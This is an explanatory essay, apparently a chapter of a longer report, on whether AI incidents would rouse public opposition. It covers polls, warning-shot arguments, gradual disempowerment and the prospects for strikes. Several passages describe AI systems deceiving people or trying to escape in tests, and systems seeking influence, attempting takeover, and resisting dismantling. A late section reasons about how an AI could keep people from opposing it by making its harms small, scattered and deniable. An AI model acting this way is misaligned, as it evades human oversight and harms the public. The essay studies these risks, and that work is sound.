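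People may worry about something without giving it priority. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Respondents weren't asked to choose between AI and issues such as prices or health care, so the result doesn't show that they care more about AI. Kremer predicted that data centres would be a defining issue in the elections of November 2026 and in 2028, but organizers have an interest in making such predictions.

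Polls are an even weaker guide to who will act. The United States has more than 260 million adults, so the 50% in Pew's poll who were more concerned than excited about AI represent about 130 million people. If each of the 142 data-centre rallies in July drew 500 people, which is probably generous, the total was 71,000, or about one for every 1,800 of those concerned. Answering a pollster takes almost no effort, whereas anyone considering a rally has the reasons Olson gave for leaving it to others.

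The kind of danger may matter too. Research by Social Change Lab, which Transformer saw before reporting on the London march, found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

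## Would a visible AI danger rouse opposition, and could gradual harm avoid it?

People who expect mass opposition to AI often expect it to start with a warning shot, an AI incident short of catastrophe that shows the public or governments a serious danger. Others expect AI to take over work and decisions so gradually that no incident gives people a reason to resist. Each view could be right about a different kind of danger.

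### What a warning shot would have to do

The argument that a warning shot would mobilize people depends on them seeing the event, blaming it on AI, expecting something like it to happen again, and believing that someone could prevent it. If all four conditions hold, the event resembles the Three Mile Island accident, which mobilized people with no earlier antinuclear views. People won't march against AI if they think a power cut was an ordinary fault, if they blame AI but consider the event a fluke, or if they think nobody can stop the technology. Even if each condition had a 70% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all four holding would be only 24%.

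*Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an AI incident may make pauses and mandatory oversight politically possible. Governments are often reactive and find it hard to justify restricting a technology because of a harm that may never happen. After an incident, campaigners can ask them to respond to a failure that has already occurred.

How much people notice an event depends less on its technical severity than on how it disrupts their lives. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026), which argues for halting the development of more capable general AI, compares two cyberattacks that did not involve AI agents. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security community. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies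 fuel to the southeastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, and drivers queued to panic-buy petrol. Hardly anyone outside the industry had to go without anything because of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which may help explain why it didn't obviously enlarge the crowds at AI protests.

The same post adds that the event must come early enough for people to respond, and must make them want less AI. After a cyberattack, companies and governments may instead decide that they need better AI to defend themselves.

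### Why there may be no fire alarm

Seeing a danger isn't always enough to make people react. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes an experiment, published by Latané and Darley in 1968, in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but in five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. When the other two people were actors pretending not to care, only 10% of students responded. Each student looked to the others for signs of alarm and saw people trying to seem calm.

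A fire alarm solves this problem, although it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky argued that nothing would play this role for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most kinds of thinking that people can. Sceptics could always say that an impressive result showed only that the task was easier than it looked, as with chess after a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Even leading experts can misjudge how close a technology is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew in 1903.

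The argument concerns signs that AGI is near, not accidents that injure people. Experts could keep disagreeing about when AGI will arrive while everyone agrees that an AI system has just caused a blackout. In the protest model by Correa and her co-authors, a large enough shock works much like a fire alarm, since each citizen can infer that others are angry too.

Readers of the essay also noted that people respond to fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. One suggested asking AI researchers in advance what would count as an alarm for them. A researcher who has publicly named the result that would change her mind will find that result harder to explain away when it comes.

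Worrying about powerful AI is also much less embarrassing than it was in 2017. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that by September 2026 leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and that 69% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed that news. This weakens the part of Yudkowsky's argument that depends on fear of looking foolish. It doesn't refute him, because he allowed that the signs might become blatant shortly before the end.

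People can also disagree about whether an incident is a warning. In a comment that a reader quotes under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, the writer Gwern says that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". He was responding to the hostile behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, which some people found alarming and others considered a minor bug. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that when AI systems tried to escape or deceive people in laboratory tests, each case was easy to dismiss because it was rare and contrived, and the next was only slightly worse and no longer news.

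### Would governments respond?

Soares thinks governments could fail to respond well even to a disaster that everyone notices. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, he (writing as So8res, 2022) treated Covid-19 as a practice run. The pandemic had killed millions of people, and a laboratory accident was one possible cause. He thought governments should at least have banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Governments didn't ban it, even though few researchers do this work and no large industry depends on it. Restricting AI would be much harder, because enormous economic forces favor it and the argument for catastrophe is more abstract.

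The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a government may be bad at one thing and good at something harder, and that Covid-19 is only one example. But he put the chance of a sane response to AI at only around 10%. Another reader suggested that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons had been harder than banning gain-of-function research would be. Kaj Sotala, however, recalled a finding by the researcher Anders Sandberg that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them, which is discouraging for attempts to ban AI.

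Covid-19 may also be a poor test because nobody has established where the virus came from. A government that believes it came from animals would not see the pandemic as a warning about laboratories. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares's, answered that governments had also neglected vaccines, which protect people whatever a virus's origin. He also thought the leap from a failure of today's AI to the danger of superintelligence would be larger than the leap from a possible laboratory leak to a proven one.

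The record on gain-of-function research isn't quite as bleak as Soares suggests. A reader of his post noted that an uproar in 2011 was followed in 2014 by a moratorium on American funding, which later lapsed. *Will there be warning shots?* reports that by 2025 the United States again seemed inclined to stop funding the research. Governments did respond, but slowly and in ways they could reverse. The 2011 uproar was about experiments that scientists had carried out openly, so it was clear who was responsible. This clarity may have mattered more than the number of deaths.

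Two AI researchers, Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, objected that Soares was focusing on the wrong audience. They hoped a warning shot would change what AI companies did, and hadn't been counting on governments. The companies' calls for a slowdown in 2026 fit this expectation, though a company gives up much less by calling for a slowdown than by slowing down alone.

Two other readers, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, gave rough forecasts. Lifland put the chance of at least one warning shot at 75%, the chance that people working on AI safety would have a good plan for it at 50%, and the chance that they could get the plan carried out at 35%. He gave such a plan only a 5% chance of turning a catastrophic future into a good one. Multiplied together, these come to about 0.66%. Larsen put the chance of a warning shot at under 10%, but gave an 80% chance that people would respond with more safety work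 and more caution, and a 70% chance that this would then be enough. If a warning shot does happen, the chance of success is therefore about 0.9% for Lifland and 56% for Larsen. These estimates are not quite comparable, because Lifland counted only cases where the warning shot made the difference. Still, the two disagreed far more about whether a response would work than about whether there would be one.

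Fear alone may not slow developers who are racing each other. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI in which a disaster harms the loser as much as the winner. For illustration, suppose a developer thinks the risk of disaster is 10% whoever wins. A warning shot that makes the disaster look ten times worse reduces the value of winning and of losing equally, so the developer has no less reason to race. If it instead thinks the risk is 5% with its own system and 15% with its rival's, the warning gives it more reason to finish first. In the model, a warning shot can help if it leads governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for harm, which is a reason to think outside pressure matters.

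### Opinion after the incidents of 2026

Public opinion moved only a little after the break-in at Hugging Face and a departing Anthropic researcher's public warning. The Straits Times reports that the share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August 2026 to 39% in September. This was the highest share since the question was first asked in March, but with 1,277 respondents, a three-point change could easily be due to chance. The August poll also came after the break-in became public, so the comparison can't show the break-in's full effect.

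Most Americans already favoured restraint before any of this happened. In Verasight's summer 2025 survey, *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67% of Americans favoured pausing development of AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until regulation was stronger. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, 55% said that slowing AI development would be a good thing. The questions differ, so the lower figure isn't evidence that support fell. A warning shot did not have to persuade most Americans that AI was moving too fast, because many already thought so.

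A crowd that forms after an AI accident may agree that something went wrong without agreeing on what to demand. In a September poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About three quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were optimistic about scientific advances from AI.

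Campaigners also disagree about which dangers to emphasize. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) finds little strong evidence that prominent warnings of human extinction increased public interest in regulating AI, and recommends emphasizing concrete harms. Sign-ups to PauseAI's British campaign surged after a warning about extinction, which is some evidence that such warnings can mobilize people, although news of the break-ins may have contributed.

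Survey experiments could separate these influences by telling randomly chosen people about different incidents. Two recent ones address related questions, but neither is designed to test how people react to an accident. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to learn why AI has not become strongly polarizing, even though people widely expect it to transform the labour market. *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, a planned experiment with about 1,500 Americans, will compare attitudes to AI in weapons and in courtrooms.

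### How people could lose influence while their lives improve

Most of this debate would not apply to a danger that produced no dramatic incident. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power. Companies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Labour receives about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do this work better and more cheaply, competition will push institutions to use it, and they will then have less reason to give people what they want.

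Each step can bring benefits. Suppose a town lets an AI system decide planning applications. Residents get an answer in a day instead of six months, but lose the chance to argue with a planning officer, which few of them ever used. Anyone who wants to reverse the change must ask their neighbours to accept the old delays. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, in which citizens have less and less say. They also describe an economy in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete. Workers would be losing their bargaining power during the years when they felt best off.

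Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a similar process in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expected machine learning to become very good at achieving what we can measure, such as a fall in reported crime, and less good at achieving what we care about, such as preventing crime. People could then miss the problem because the systems would be improving the figures people check. He thought this could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe". But he also described systems that come to seek influence and eventually cause sudden breakdowns, so a gradual loss of control could still end abruptly.

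By then it might be too late to reverse course. In an interview with AXRP (2021), an AI safety podcast, Christiano imagined people having handed over their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. People would have to rely on the system, and it would be powerful enough to stop them from dismantling it.

### Strikes without workers

Even people who noticed the harm could lose their usual means of resistance. Kulveit and colleagues note that strikes lose force if employers can replace strikers with AI, and that boycotts do too if people have a shrinking share of the money. They compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which depends less on its citizens and can more easily ignore them. Governments also depend on police and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, while automated forces wouldn't. Surveillance could also let a government stop unrest before it grew.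 Zhukov's finding that countries with more secret police agencies had lower thresholds for deterring opposition gives some support to the concern about surveillance.

A simple calculation shows how workers could miss their chance to oppose automation. Suppose their losses grow to 40 as automation spreads, while their chance of winning a strike falls from one half to zero. A strike would itself lose them 3, so they strike when their chance of winning multiplied by their losses so far exceeds 3.

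| Share of work automated | Chance of success | Loss so far | Chance × loss | Do they strike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 | 4 | 1.8 | No |
| 20% | 0.40 | 8 | 3.2 | Yes |
| 50% | 0.25 | 20 | 5.0 | Yes |
| 80% | 0.10 | 32 | 3.2 | Yes |
| 90% | 0.05 | 36 | 1.8 | No |

Early on, the workers could win a strike but have too little reason to call one, and by the end they have a strong reason but can no longer win. If striking cost 6 instead of 3, they would never strike. If they could foresee the full loss of 40 when only a tenth of the work had gone, and a strike could prevent it, the product would be 0.45 × 40 = 18 and they would strike at once. The example is not from Kulveit and colleagues, and it leaves out free riding.

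### Objections to the gradual account

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines two gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, and observes that such accounts assume uninterrupted AI progress. Public opposition could interrupt that progress, so a scenario that assumes progress will continue isn't evidence that opposition will fail.

People can also have influence without doing work that others need. British pensioners could not strike over their tiny pension rise in 2000, but they could vote, and they got a much larger rise the next year. In the calculation above, voters' chance of success might hardly fall as automation spread. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that votes matter only while officials and security forces carry out the result, and that politicians may come to rely on AI to write and interpret the laws. That is fair for a very automated state,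 but it suggests that people would lose their influence later than their jobs.

Honest AI advisers might warn people about what they were losing, and might tell a citizen more about a new law than any newspaper now does. Kulveit and colleagues don't think this would be enough, because competition can push whole institutions away from what people want even when each system does what its user asks. People who know about a collective problem can still be tempted to leave it to others, as Barrett and Dannenberg's students showed when they proposed high targets and then broke their pledges.

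### Four scenarios

The evidence from earlier movements suggests that different conditions would matter most in different AI scenarios.

| Scenario | Visibility | Speed | Attribution | Remaining capacity to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large accident | High | Hours to months | Often disputed | Mostly intact |
| Open attempt to take control | High once it begins | Possibly very fast | Clear | Depends on how powerful the AI is |
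| Steady job loss | High for those who lose jobs | Years | Divided between AI, employers and the economy | Falls as employers need fewer workers |
| Slow transfer of decisions | Low | Years or decades | Spread across many institutions | Falls with little outward sign |

After a large accident, opposition would probably depend on whether people could attribute the harm to AI. Koopmans and Duyvendak's comparison of reactions to Chernobyl shows that people need a target as well as a danger to mobilize, and with AI even the cause may be unclear. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* considers a pandemic that someone starts with AI's help. The virus might carry no trace of that help, and any records could be spread over several accounts or held by a company that prefers to hide them. A cyberattack may be easier to trace to AI, because AI agents change code fast enough to reveal their involvement.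 But when hackers disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, AI's role was not immediately clear.

In an open attempt to take control, people would know who was responsible, and whether they resisted would depend mostly on whether they believed they could win. Ghetto uprisings almost always came when people had little hope left of surviving by staying passive. People who thought obeying a powerful AI system would keep them safe might obey, as the workers in Łódź did. *Will there be warning shots?* argues that a superintelligence would not attempt a takeover it might lose, so an attempt that people could defeat would come from a weaker system. Such a failed attempt would be close to an ideal warning shot, because the culprit would be clear and people could still respond. Barclay and Benard's experiment suggests that people cooperate more readily against a rival than against an impersonal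 danger, though nobody knows whether they would regard an AI system as a rival.

For steady job loss, organization matters most. Workers who lose their jobs one at a time are in the same position as immigrants facing separate deportations, and a slow decline gives them no common date to act on. In an early 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 41% of employed Americans were at least somewhat worried about losing their job or working hours to AI. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the Associated Press, was worried that self-driving trucks would take his job but said he could do nothing to control AI, the Los Angeles Times reports. A union could give someone like him a way to act, as the Hollywood unions did for writers and actors in 2023, but it would have to do so while employers still needed its members.

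The slow transfer of decisions is the hardest of these to oppose. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as having no single agent and no single defining event, so people have no culprit to blame and no event to react to. Opposition would depend on a clear sign of what was happening while people could still reverse it. Residents of Love Canal mobilized when they learned about waste that had been there for decades, while residents of Flammable had only contradictory hints. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence directly, for example by tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. Publishing such a figure might make the loss more apparent, as the record of a lake's frozen winters did for climate change in Liu's experiment.

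### If an AI system wanted to avoid opposition

An AI system might pursue a goal that people would oppose if they understood it. If it could anticipate their reaction, it would have the same reason to avoid blame as the politicians in Pierson's study of welfare cuts. Small harms give each person little reason to act. Harms divided among people who don't know one another are harder to organize against, and harms that someone can plausibly deny leave nobody to confront. This argument about incentives applies to almost any goal that people could obstruct, but it doesn't show that any particular system behaves this way. A system strong enough to defeat all opposition would have much less need to hide.

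Secrecy is hard to maintain for long. If a system caused 100 harms and each independently had a 2% chance of being traced to it, the chance that at least one would be traced is about 87%. The first systems to attempt hidden harm might also be those that most overestimated their abilities, and so be more likely to make mistakes. But one discovery may not be enough to rouse opposition. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, suggested in reply to Soares that people might blame an incident on one company's bad chief executive and conclude nothing about AI in general.

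Investigators make it more likely that harm from AI will be detected. After the break-in at Hugging Face, outside evaluators reconstructed much of what OpenAI's agents had done. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) presents a framework for tracking early signs that people are losing control of AI and reporting them to policymakers in time. Because such monitoring doesn't depend on the public noticing anything, it is especially useful against slow or hidden harms.

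Rival companies, foreign governments and opposition politicians may also gain from exposing a harm. That motive makes their accusations easier to dismiss, and rivals that use similar systems may keep quiet about a flaw they share. Exposure still seems more likely than not over a long enough period, but it might come when people can no longer do much about the harm.

### Opposition without control

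Even a large movement may come too late to give people control over AI, since the point of no return may pass long before anyone is hurt. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* notes that people might be happy at that point and not realize they had passed it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes the milder argument that early choices shape later ones and that the opportunity to set good rules may not last.

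A movement can also demand the wrong remedy. *Will there be warning shots?* notes that after the September 11 attacks in 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. A minor AI accident could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government had one ready. It could just as easily lead to a larger military AI programme. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question what makes a warning shot lead to effective change, and proposes studying historical cases to answer it.

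A movement against job loss could win and still leave people with less control. Workers might force the government to replace their wages with a guaranteed income, paid for by taxes on AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this makes people dependent on the state just as the state stops depending on their taxes. The protesters would recover their lost income, but a later government that wanted to cut it would have less to fear from them.
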